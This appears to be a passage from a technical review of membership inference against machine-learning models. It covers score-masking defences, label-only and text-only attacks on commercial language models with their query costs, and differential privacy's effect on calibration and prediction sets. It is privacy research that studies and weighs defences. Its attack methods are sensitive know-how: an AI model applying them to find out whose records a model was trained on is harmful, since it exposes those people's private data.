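Rounding can therefore work better against an attack that depends on tiny differences in a score, such as the face reconstruction that Fredrikson and colleagues stopped in 2015, than against one that compares a record's scores with those from shadow models. Returning only the top score hides the other scores, which can also be evidence that a record was in the training data. For example, label smoothing makes these scores unusually even for training pictures.

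### MemGuard and the case against false scores

Jia and colleagues introduced MemGuard in 2019 to alter scores deliberately. The service first trains its own membership classifier to stand in for the attacker. For each query, it then looks for a change to the scores that brings this classifier's estimated chance of membership to 50%. The top class must stay the same, the scores must still total 100%, and the average size of the change must stay within a set limit. MemGuard returns the same scores for the same input, because otherwise an attacker could repeat the query and average out the noise.

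Suppose a network scores three classes at 95%, 4% and 1%, and the stand-in classifier rates the record a likely member. MemGuard might find that scores of 62%, 30% and 8% would make the classifier give even odds of membership. The changes add up to 66 points, so with a budget of 33, MemGuard would return the altered scores with a probability of one half and the real ones otherwise. A user who receives 62% can't tell whether the network's real score was that low.

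Rezaei and colleagues object that many applications need a reliable measure of confidence, which scores altered in this way no longer provide. They add that if an application doesn't need one, the provider could return only the label and avoid such defences. They still included a version of MemGuard in their tests of ensembles because earlier work had found that it outperformed other ways of masking the scores.

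A small budget would keep MemGuard's scores roughly right, but it would also leave most of the real scores in place and so protect less. The objection therefore seems sound for MemGuard. Rezaei and colleagues raise it against most methods that hide or change scores after training. It partly applies to their own fix for ensembles, which hides how many networks disagreed, but not to the three-group example, where the reported numbers mean exactly what a user would take them to mean.

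MemGuard optimises its changes to the confidence scores against one stand-in classifier, so an attacker who uses different evidence may not be fooled. It also never changes the predicted label, so it can't affect an attack that uses only labels.

### What a bare label reveals

Even when a model returns only the label, an attacker can do more than the gap attack, which just checks whether the label is right. Training on a record usually makes the model's label for it more stable when the input changes slightly. The attacker can measure this by submitting many altered copies of the record and counting how often the label changes.

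Rezaei and colleagues used one such method, the sampling attack, which makes random changes to the input. For example, suppose a small random change leaves the label unchanged 90% of the time for members and 70% of the time for non-members. With one altered copy, the attacker's advantage is 0.2. With 20 copies, the attacker can classify a record as a member if at least 17 keep their label. If the copies behave independently, this catches 87% of members and falsely flags 11% of non-members, for an advantage of 0.76.

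The count works much like a confidence score rebuilt from labels. Like a confidence score, it can be high for easy records the model never trained on, because they keep their label under most changes. The attacker can correct for this with shadow models, as Aerni and colleagues did in their attack on HAMP.

Another approach searches for the smallest change to a record that alters its predicted label. This change tends to be larger for training records. Each search can take many queries, and Rezaei and colleagues left these attacks out of their tests because they are so inefficient. A service can therefore make label-only attacks harder by limiting queries. But Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that such attacks could match those that use confidence scores, so hiding the scores isn't enough to protect a model that behaves differently on its training records.

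A service that returns coarse confidence groups gives this kind of attacker slightly more information. Each altered copy of a record produces a label and one of three confidence levels, so the attacker can see when a small change moves the record from one level to the next.

### Which language model services return token probabilities

A language model's provider might hide the probability of each token. OpenAI's *Create a model response*, a reference page for developers, lists these probabilities as an optional part of the output. But OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide to newer models, tells developers to leave the option out unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't, so developers can't get token probabilities from those two. The guide doesn't cover the GPT-6.2 models.

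When OpenAI does return probabilities, it also limits how many alternatives it shows. *Class ResponseTextDoneEvent.Logprob*, a page about OpenAI's Java library, refers to the 20 most likely tokens. The limit was five in OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023).

Google added token probabilities to Gemini on Vertex AI, its cloud platform, in July 2025. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) says they cover the chosen token and its top alternatives. The number of alternatives can range from 1 to 20, according to the documentation for LangChain, a software library for building on language models. Google's newer Interactions interface may not offer token probabilities, according to a developer's forum post, *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*.

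Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes an interface that lets developers use Claude with OpenAI's software. The interface ignores requests for token probabilities and always leaves that part of the reply empty.

Even where these services return probabilities, the attacks on fine-tuned models need more than the documentation describes. They score a text that the attacker submits, and Lu and colleagues assume that the service gives a probability for every token of any answer the attacker chooses, but OpenAI and Google describe probabilities for tokens that the model generates. An attacker could work around this by submitting the text before a given token, requesting one more token, and checking whether the real one is among the 20 alternatives. That takes one query per token, and it fails for the least likely tokens, which are often the most revealing. If "parrot" ranks 50th after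 "The neighbours'", the attacker learns only that its probability is below that of the 20th token.

These restrictions also affect ordinary users. A GPT-6 Astra user who wants to know how sure the model is has to ask it, but the confidence that language models state in words is often much too high.

### Estimating the hidden probabilities

An attacker who receives only text can estimate a word's probability by asking for the next word many times. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, turned this idea into an attack called WPMIA. For each word $x_i$ in a text, they collect $M$ next-word replies $\hat{x}_1, \dots, \hat{x}_M$ to the preceding words and calculate

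$$\hat{p}(x_i) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \exp\left(\frac{\text{sim}(x_i, \hat{x}_j) - 1}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $\text{sim}$ measures how similar two words are in meaning, with a maximum of 1, and $\tau$ controls how much a similar word counts as a match. Suppose the attacker asks ten times what follows "The neighbours' parrot speaks fluent". The model replies "Welsh" twice, "French" five times and "nonsense" three times. With $\tau$ at 0.1 and a similarity of 0.8 between "Welsh" and "French", each "French" counts as 0.135 of a match, while "nonsense" counts as almost nothing. The estimate for "Welsh" is (2 + 5 × 0.135) / 10, or about 27%.

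Averaging the logarithms of these estimates approximates the loss attack's score. Against a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, this approximate score had an AUROC of 0.588 on WikiMIA's shortest texts, compared with 0.635 for the score computed from the real probabilities. The loss attack's signal was already weak, and hiding the probabilities removed only part of it.

The full attack repeats the estimates after placing other texts in front. One set of these prefixes consists of known non-members and another of known members. If $L_0$ is the average log-probability without a prefix, and $L_{\text{non}}$ and $L_{\text{mem}}$ are the averages with each kind of prefix, the membership score is

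$$\frac{L_{\text{non}} - L_{\text{mem}}}{L_0}$$

All three averages are negative. If a text's averages are −2.0 without a prefix, −2.6 after a non-member prefix and −1.8 after a member prefix, its score is 0.4. A second text with averages of −2.0, −2.1 and −1.9 scores 0.1, so the first text is the better candidate for membership. With both prefixes, the AUROC against the Pythia model rose from 0.588 to 0.848.

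Niu and colleagues then attacked three commercial models. Guessing would identify 5% of members at the false-positive rate they chose:

| Model | AUROC | TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.663 | 22.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.782 | 36.5% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 0.910 | 67.3% |

The average TPR is 42.0%. If 1% of the texts an attacker checked were members, about 8% of the flagged texts would be members. The attack made nearly 240,000 requests to each model, ten for each word under each of the three conditions. This cost $78 for Gemini and $267, or roughly a dollar per text, for GPT-5 Chat. Using fewer samples makes the attack cheaper but less accurate. On WikiMIA, cutting the number of samples per word from 100 to 10 lowered the AUROC against Pythia from 0.845 to 0.683.

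These results are less alarming because the test did not measure membership alone. It used WikiMIA-25, which Yi and Li (2026) built from Wikipedia for *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild*. The members are texts about events added in 2015 and 2016, and the non-members are texts about events added between March and September 2025. The two groups therefore differ in date as well as membership, as they do in the original WikiMIA. The commercial test was also small. After Niu and colleagues set aside seven texts of each kind as prefixes, 113 members and 113 non-members remained, so a false-positive rate of 5% is only five or six non-members.

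The prefixes may make the date problem worse. They come from the same two periods as the texts under test, so a model could find a text from 2016 easier to continue after seven other texts from 2016 than after seven from 2025, even if it had never trained on that text. One of Niu and colleagues' checks fits this explanation. When they used correctly labelled members and non-members from GitHub, a site for sharing code, as prefixes for Wikipedia texts, the AUROC fell to 0.565. The check is inconclusive, because code is so unlike an encyclopedia article that these prefixes could also disrupt a real membership signal.

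The texts were the same for all three models, so the large differences between the models show that the attack depends on more than the texts alone. But a model that is better at recognising when a text was written would also produce a higher score. On ordinary web pages from MIMIR, where dates differ less, the AUROC was between 0.53 and 0.57 across four sizes of Pythia model.

### Completions and quizzes

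Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, used a simpler method. They gave a model the start of a text, had it write several continuations, and measured how much of the real ending each one reproduced. An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive words. Coverage is the share of the real ending made up of n-grams that also occur in the continuation and meet a minimum length.

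Suppose the real ending is "speaks fluent Welsh and swears in French" and the model writes "speaks fluent Welsh but sings in French". If a match must be at least three words long, only "speaks fluent Welsh" counts, so the coverage is three words out of seven, or 43%. The attacker can take the highest coverage among all continuations, since a model is unlikely to reproduce a long passage by accident.

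On WikiMIA, this attack had an AUROC of 0.64 against one version of GPT-3.5. An earlier text-only attack, in which the model chooses the original passage from a list of paraphrases, reached 0.55. Hallinan and colleagues acknowledged the date problem in WikiMIA and built a harder test to reduce it. The members are Wikipedia summaries from the end of 2016, and the non-members are versions of the same summaries from 2024 or later. The topics match, and the lengths differ by at most 20%. However, a revised summary may still contain sentences from the old one, so some non-members could include text the model trained on.

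The third text-only attack asks the model factual questions. In *Pop Quiz Attack*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 write four multiple-choice questions about each record, and they labelled the record a member if the target model answered at least two correctly. This rule is lenient, because with four options per question, a model that guessed at random would get two or more right 26% of the time. Requiring four correct answers would cut that to 0.4%, although some facts are easier to guess than others.

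Chen and colleagues fine-tuned six models and tested the attack on them. They trained each model on half of a dataset and used the other half as non-members. The datasets covered security news, descriptions of fiction, film and television data, and synthetic medical records. The attack's average AUROC was 0.873. On the four open models, three existing attacks averaged 0.667, although at least two of them used token probabilities or a specially trained reference model.

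The tests differ a great deal in how well they isolate membership:

| Test | Members | Non-members | What else could separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| WPMIA on commercial models | Wikipedia texts from 2015–2016 | Wikipedia texts from 2025 | Date and topic |
| N-gram coverage, books | Famous books | Books published after 2023 | Date and fame |
| N-gram coverage, harder Wikipedia test | Summaries from the end of 2016 | The same summaries from 2024 or later | Later edits |
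| N-gram coverage, fine-tuning data | Instruction datasets that the developers used | Instruction datasets that they rejected | Source and perhaps quality |
| Pop Quiz | Half of each dataset | The other half | Little, if the split was random |

The Pop Quiz result is the most convincing of these, but it concerns fine-tuning on a small dataset. That probably explains why the two studies differ on how vulnerable GPT-4o is. Hallinan and colleagues, who mostly tested for text from pretraining, found that it resisted their attack better than older models. In the Pop Quiz experiments, Chen and colleagues had trained GPT-4o on the records being tested, and it was the most vulnerable model, with an average AUROC of 0.950. Hallinan and colleagues interpret the resistance they found as a sign of better privacy protection in newer models. But a chat model may also paraphrase a passage instead of repeating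 it, which lowers its coverage score without removing anything it has memorised.

A provider can't block the quiz by withholding confidence scores, because the quiz is a version of the gap attack and uses only whether each answer is right. Chen and colleagues tried adding protective instructions to the prompt, which lowered the average AUROC to 0.753, and filtering inputs or outputs, which lowered it to 0.731. Stronger filtering would soon interfere with the model's purpose, because a company that fine-tunes a model on its own records usually wants it to answer questions about them, and each correct answer is also evidence of what was in the training data.

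## Differential privacy and its cost to calibration

Instead of changing a model's output, a developer can limit how much any one record affects the model itself. Differential privacy (DP) makes this limit precise. A randomised training method $M$ satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-DP if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $S$ of possible results,

$$P(M(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(M(D') \in S) + \delta$$

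A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy. The second number, $\delta$, is a small allowance for failure, often 0.00001.

### The limit on attacks

Suppose $D$ contains Anna's record and $D'$ doesn't, and let $S$ be all the models that would lead an attacker to call Anna a member. The probability on the left is then the attack's true-positive rate, and the one on the right is its false-positive rate:

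$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{FPR} + \delta$$

The same argument applied to "non-member" guesses gives a second limit, $1 - \text{FPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}(1 - \text{TPR}) + \delta$. Both must hold, whatever method the attacker uses. With $\delta$ at 0.00001, they allow the following:

| | $\varepsilon = 1$ | $\varepsilon = 8$ |
|---|---|---|
| $e^{\varepsilon}$ | 2.72 | 2,981 |
| Highest possible TPR at 1% FPR | 2.7% | 99.97% |
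| Highest possible TPR at 0.001% FPR | 0.004% | 3.0% |

With $\varepsilon = 1$, an attack can barely improve on guessing, but with $\varepsilon = 8$, a common choice in experiments, the guarantee barely limits an attack at 1% FPR. Even at the stricter rate, if 1% of the people an attacker checks are members, up to 97% of those flagged could be members. These are upper bounds, and real attacks usually fall well short of them.

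The second limit also restricts overfitting. Applied to the gap attack, it means the average error rate on new data can't exceed $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the error rate on training data, plus $\delta$. With $\varepsilon = 1$, a model that gets 10% of its training records wrong will get at most about 27% of new records wrong.

The guarantee holds for anything anyone later does with the model, as long as they don't use the private data again. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) states this rule, which is called post-processing. If an attacker calls Anna a member whenever a chatbot's reply includes "90% sure" about her blood group, the models that produce this reply are another set $S$. The limit therefore covers scores, labels and confidence stated in words, whether or not they are calibrated.

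### How DP-SGD works

Developers usually obtain this guarantee with differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). Ordinary training repeatedly adjusts the model's weights using a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change that would reduce the loss. DP-SGD modifies each step:

1. Draw a random batch of training examples and compute a separate gradient for each.
2. Clip the gradients by shrinking any that is longer than a threshold $C$ to length $C$.
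3. Average the clipped gradients.
4. Add random noise in proportion to $C$, and update the weights.

For a batch of $B$ examples with gradients $g_i$, weights $\theta$ and learning rate $\eta$, the update is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta \left( \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i} g_i \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\right) + \text{noise} \right)$$

Clipping limits how far one person's record can move the weights, and the noise hides a movement of that size. The total $\varepsilon$ depends on the amount of noise, the batch size and the number of steps.

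Clipping can make a model overconfident. Suppose 100 indistinguishable photographs carry the label "cat" 90 times and "dog" 10 times, and the model's confidence in "cat" is $p$. Without clipping, cross-entropy loss makes each cat photograph push the score for "cat" up in proportion to $1 - p$ and each dog photograph push it down in proportion to $p$. These pushes balance when $90(1 - p) = 10p$, so confidence settles at the correct 90%.

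If DP-SGD clips these gradients at 0.1, each dog photograph contributes a gradient of only 0.1 against "cat". The balance becomes $90(1 - p) = 10 \times 0.1$, and confidence rises to 98.9%. The model still predicts "cat" and is still right 90% of the time, but it is now overconfident because clipping has weakened the examples that would have lowered its confidence.

The noise has no such bias, since it is equally likely to push a score up or down. In *On the Convergence and Calibration of Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, Bu, Wang and Long (2021) proved that with infinitely small training steps, clipping affects the path that training takes but noise does not. They proposed global clipping, which multiplies all gradients by the same factor and discards any above a cut-off. In the example, this would restore the 90% as long as the cut-off was high enough to keep the gradients from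 the dog photographs. With a cut-off of 0.8, it would discard them once $p$ passed 80%, and confidence would climb towards 100%.

### How badly calibrated private models are

The most thorough measurements come from Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at the Calibration of Differentially Private Learners*. They adapted pretrained models to three image tasks and four language tasks, with and without DP at $\varepsilon = 8$. They then recalibrated the private models with either temperature scaling or Platt scaling, which multiplies the logits by a matrix and adds an offset. The table shows the ECE on new data:

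| Task | Without DP | With DP | DP and temperature scaling | DP and Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 7.9% | 9.0% | 2.2% | 1.2% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 10.6% | 13.0% | 7.6% | 10.4% |
| Food101 (dishes) | 3.5% | 15.4% | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| MNLI (whether one sentence implies another) | 7.0% | 16.6% | 8.5% | 4.9% |
| QNLI (whether a passage answers a question) | 2.8% | 14.9% | 9.2% | 3.1% |
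| QQP (duplicate questions) | 8.9% | 13.0% | 6.4% | 6.7% |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 4.3% | 10.5% | 6.7% | 2.0% |

DP roughly doubled the average ECE, from 6.4% to 13.2%. Temperature scaling lowered it to 6.6% and Platt scaling to 4.8%. The comparison slightly favors the private models because Zhang and colleagues did not recalibrate the non-private ones.

Clipping looks like the main cause of the overconfidence. When Zhang and colleagues kept the noise but removed the clipping, the ECE fell sharply. Lower accuracy doesn't explain the overconfidence, because on MNLI a non-private model that stopped training early had nearly the same accuracy as the private model (84.2% versus 82.8%) but a much lower ECE (2.9% versus 16.6%). Removing clipping also removes the privacy guarantee, since nothing then limits one record's influence. Global clipping lowered the ECE by one to five points on the image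 tasks and hardly at all on the language tasks.

The problem is much smaller on an easy task. *When Gradient Clipping Becomes a Control Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2026) reports an ECE of 2.3% for handwritten digits at $\varepsilon = 8$, rising to 3.4% at $\varepsilon = 0.5$. Accuracy fell from 97.5% to 94.0% over the same range, so clipping may not account for the whole increase in ECE.

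This overconfidence differs from the kind that exposes training data. The private QNLI model had a similarly high ECE on its training data and on new data, unlike most of the networks that Carrell and colleagues studied. Its overconfidence was therefore not a sign that it had memorised particular records, and lowering its confidence on members and non-members alike needn't reveal which records are members. A model can be both private and well calibrated on average, provided the recalibration is private too.

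Recalibration works less well when the test data differs from the data used to fit it. Zhang and colleagues tested the MNLI model on HANS, a collection of sentence pairs designed to mislead such models. The private model was right 52% of the time, but its average confidence was nearly 100%. Temperature scaling fitted on MNLI reduced the ECE only from 47.9% to 35.4%.

### Private language models have the opposite problem

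DP makes language models' token probabilities flatter instead of more extreme, according to Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*. They fine-tuned the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles written after its original training data was collected. The private versions spread probability over more tokens, especially with a smaller $\varepsilon$.

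Models trained with DP also stated more falsehoods. When the models wrote articles about AI products and research, an automated checker judged 37.7% of the claims correct without DP, 33.8% at $\varepsilon = 16$ and 31.6% at $\varepsilon = 8$. The original model, which had never trained on these articles, scored 32.9%. The difference at $\varepsilon = 16$ could be due to chance, but the gap is larger for VaultGemma, a Google model pretrained with DP at $\varepsilon = 2$. It scored 39.5% on science articles, compared with 50.4% for its closest non-private counterpart and 39.1% for GPT-2 XL, which predates the articles.

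A model that has learned less should be less certain, so its flatter probabilities aren't necessarily worse calibrated. But the ranking of the tokens also changed on the new articles, and temperature scaling can't correct that.

The cause seems to be the noise rather than the clipping. Ramesh and colleagues taught GPT-2 invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries, keeping the clipping threshold fixed and varying the noise. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. At $\varepsilon = 30$, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, and at $\varepsilon = 13$ or below, even that wasn't enough. A classifier can still learn despite the noise because thousands of examples share the patterns it needs. A rare fact can be lost in the noise even if it is public, because DP has no easy way to distinguish it from a private one.

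### Protecting the data used for recalibration

Recalibration needs labelled records that the model hasn't trained on, and the privacy guarantee from training doesn't cover those records. If a hospital trains a model with DP and then fits a temperature to another 500 patients' records without DP, those 500 patients have no DP guarantee.

Zhang and colleagues avoid this by setting aside a random tenth of the data before training and fitting the temperature to it with DP-SGD. Each person's record is in only one of the two parts, so if both steps satisfy DP with $\varepsilon = 8$, the whole procedure does too. Using the same records for both steps would give a combined $\varepsilon$ of up to 16 under the basic composition rule, which adds the two values. A temperature fitted without DP gave nearly the same ECE on every task. The smaller training set reduced accuracy by at most about one percentage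 point.

Conformal prediction, the usual method for producing prediction sets, gives each record in a calibration set a score of one minus the model's probability for the true label. To produce sets that contain the right label 90% of the time, it finds a threshold that about 90% of these scores don't exceed. Then, for each new input, it returns every label whose score is at or below the threshold. With 1,000 calibration records, the threshold is the 901st smallest score, so publishing it reveals one person's exact score.

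Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Private Prediction Sets*, choose the threshold at random instead, from a grid of $m$ possible values, with much higher probabilities for values near the right rank. Adding or removing one record hardly changes those probabilities. To make up for the randomness, the method aims for a higher rank than usual. For $n$ calibration records and an allowed error rate of $\alpha$, it aims for

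$$\tilde{q} = \frac{(n+1)(1-\alpha)}{n(1-\gamma\alpha)} + \frac{2}{\varepsilon n}\log\frac{m}{\gamma\alpha}$$

where $\gamma$ is a tuning number between 0 and 1. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 1, $\alpha$ is 0.1, $m$ is 1,000 and $\gamma$ is 0.05. With 1,000 calibration records, the method aims for 93.0% instead of 90%, and with 10,000 it aims for 90.7%. The sets then contain the right label at least 90% of the time, a property called coverage, but they may be larger than necessary.

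On CIFAR-10, with 5,000 calibration records and $\varepsilon = 8$, making the threshold private hardly enlarged the prediction sets. Training the model privately enlarged them more, because it lowered the model's accuracy from 73% to 67%. In a test on chest X-rays with 1,000 calibration images, median coverage was 90.4%. Angelopoulos and colleagues had trained the X-ray model without DP, so the privacy guarantee applied to the calibration patients but not to the 4,408 training images.

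### Smaller private prediction sets

Romanus and Molinari (2025), in *Differentially Private Conformal Prediction via Quantile Binary Search*, find the threshold by repeatedly halving the range of possible scores. At each step, their method, P-COQS, counts the scores below the midpoint, adds noise to the count and keeps the half that appears to contain the threshold. They compared it with the 2021 method on simulated data with two classes, 2,400 calibration records and a target of 90%:

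| Privacy setting | Coverage, 2021 method | Coverage, P-COQS | Average set size, 2021 method | Average set size, P-COQS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100.0% | 90.0% | 2.00 | 1.40 |
| 1 | 92.2% | 90.0% | 1.48 | 1.40 |
| 3 | 90.8% | 90.0% | 1.43 | 1.40 |
| 10 | 90.2% | 90.0% | 1.41 | 1.40 |

At the strictest setting, the 2021 method nearly always returns both labels, which tells the user nothing. But the two columns don't offer the same privacy, because P-COQS uses a different scale, zero-concentrated DP, whose parameter the paper treats as interchangeable with $\varepsilon$. By the paper's own conversion formula, with $\delta$ at 0.00001, a setting of 0.1 guarantees only an $\varepsilon$ of about 2.2, and a setting of 1 guarantees about 7.8. It is therefore fairer to compare P-COQS at 0.1, where the average size is 1.40, with the 2021 method at 1.5 to 3, where it is 1.46 to 1.43. This removes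 most of P-COQS's apparent advantage, though it still looks slightly better and ran about 100 times faster.

P-COQS also guarantees coverage only approximately. When Romanus and Molinari used just 24 calibration records, coverage fell to 85.3%.

The latest method, from *Differentially Private Conformal Prediction* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), uses all the data for both training and calibration instead of dividing it. Normally this would make the threshold too low, because models fit their training records better than new ones. DP limits that difference, and a correction can account for it. In a preliminary version that protects only the training step, the correction changes the allowed error rate from $\alpha$ to $e^{-\varepsilon}(\alpha - \delta)$. For a coverage target of 90% and $\varepsilon = 1$, the threshold must cover 96.3% of the scores. At $\varepsilon = 8$, it must cover 99.997%,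 which would make most prediction sets too large to be useful.

The full version also makes the threshold private. Its adjustment for the random threshold is of the order of $2/(n\varepsilon)$, without the logarithm (about 12 in the example above) that appears in the 2021 formula. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, it often produced smaller sets than the earlier methods while achieving similar coverage, but its proof of exact coverage requires extra assumptions.

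### Models that abstain when unsure

A model can also use its confidence for selective prediction, answering only if that confidence exceeds a threshold and otherwise passing the case to a person. *Training Private Models That Know What They Don't Know* (Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues, 2023) examined how well this works under DP.

Some ways of measuring uncertainty use extra privacy budget. The networks in a deep ensemble all train on the same records, so to keep the total $\varepsilon$ at 3, each of ten networks must train with an $\varepsilon$ of roughly 0.95, which makes each one less accurate. The method that worked best needs only one training run. It saves copies of the model during training and abstains when the earlier copies' predictions differ from the final one, giving more weight to differences late in training. This uses no extra privacy budget because DP-SGD already protects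 every intermediate copy.

DP can also make a model confidently wrong about unusual cases. Rabanser and colleagues generated a cluster of 1,000 points from one class and a single distant point from another. A model trained without DP classified the distant point correctly. Models trained with $\varepsilon$ at 7, 3 and 1 all got it wrong, and their confidence in the wrong answer increased as privacy became stricter. A confidence threshold would therefore fail to filter out the mistake. DP prevents a model from relying on one person's record to learn that a region contains exceptions, but it doesn't require high confidence there. A method that lowered confidence far from most of the data could avoid this overconfidence and still be private.

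In their experiments on real data, a private model could match the accuracy of a non-private one by abstaining, but with a small $\varepsilon$ it had to leave many more cases unanswered. Recalibration wouldn't necessarily help, because calibration alone can't fix errors in ranking, as Rabanser explains in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025). If a two-class model gives a wrong answer 99% confidence and a right one 95%, temperature scaling lowers both scores but keeps them in the same order. A threshold that rejects the wrong answer will still reject the right one. The low ECEs that Zhang and colleagues achieved therefore don't show that a private model's confidence can identify which answers to withhold.

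### Weak guarantees

Because a small $\varepsilon$ lowers accuracy, developers may choose a very large one. At $\varepsilon = 100$ the formal limit on attacks is meaningless, but the clipping and noise might still help in practice. Watson and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 models trained with DP-SGD. On average, the models resisted attacks that use the loss alone. An attack with difficulty calibration still identified some members with high precision at $\varepsilon = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 1{,}000$, and became no better than guessing only as $\varepsilon$ approached 1.

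At $\varepsilon = 1{,}000$, the attack identified some pictures with over 90% precision that it missed at $\varepsilon = 10$ or below. Many of these pictures were atypical of their class, though not extreme outliers, and no general pattern explained which were most vulnerable. A developer therefore couldn't make a large $\varepsilon$ safe just by removing a few obviously strange records.

### Protecting the answers instead of the model

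DP-SGD limits what the weights reveal about the training data, so the developer can publish them. A company that only answers queries needs less protection, because small changes in the training data can greatly alter the weights without altering most answers. It could add noise to the answers instead, an approach called private prediction.

DP doesn't suit this approach well, because the noise must cover the largest change any one record could cause, and nobody can calculate that for a typical neural network. *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas, 2026) uses a different guarantee, which limits how much information the answers contain about the training set. The provider draws the real training set at random from a larger pool, so each record has a 50% chance of being in it. For each query, the provider measures how much the answer would vary between possible training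 sets and adds noise to match. If almost every possible model would answer "ship", the provider adds very little noise.

The provider also keeps track of what an attacker could have inferred from earlier answers and adjusts the noise accordingly. Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas prove that the leaked information then grows only in proportion to the number of queries, even if the attacker chooses each query after studying the previous answers. With a limit of $2^{-32}$ per query, a million queries can reveal at most 0.00023 units of information. An attacker who guesses membership correctly with probability $p$ must satisfy

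$$p \log\frac{p}{0.5} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{0.5} \le 0.00023$$

so $p$ can't exceed 51.08%. The noisy answers were still 87.79% accurate on CIFAR-10.

The paper compares the information limit to DP with $\varepsilon = 0.04$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, which puts a similar limit on the attacker's accuracy. The two guarantees differ at low false-positive rates. With no false positives, the information limit would let an attacker recognise a particular member about 7 times in 10,000, whereas DP would allow only 1 in 100,000. The information limit also assumes that the training set is drawn at random, while DP holds for every dataset.

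The limit on queries needn't be permanent. Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas used 210,000 private answers to label public pictures, then trained a new model on them. It reached 91.86% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while an attacker's accuracy could be at most 50.49%. Anyone can query this model without limit and see all its confidence scores, because it never used the private records directly. Its accuracy doesn't measure whether those scores are calibrated, but the provider could recalibrate them on public data with no further loss of privacy.
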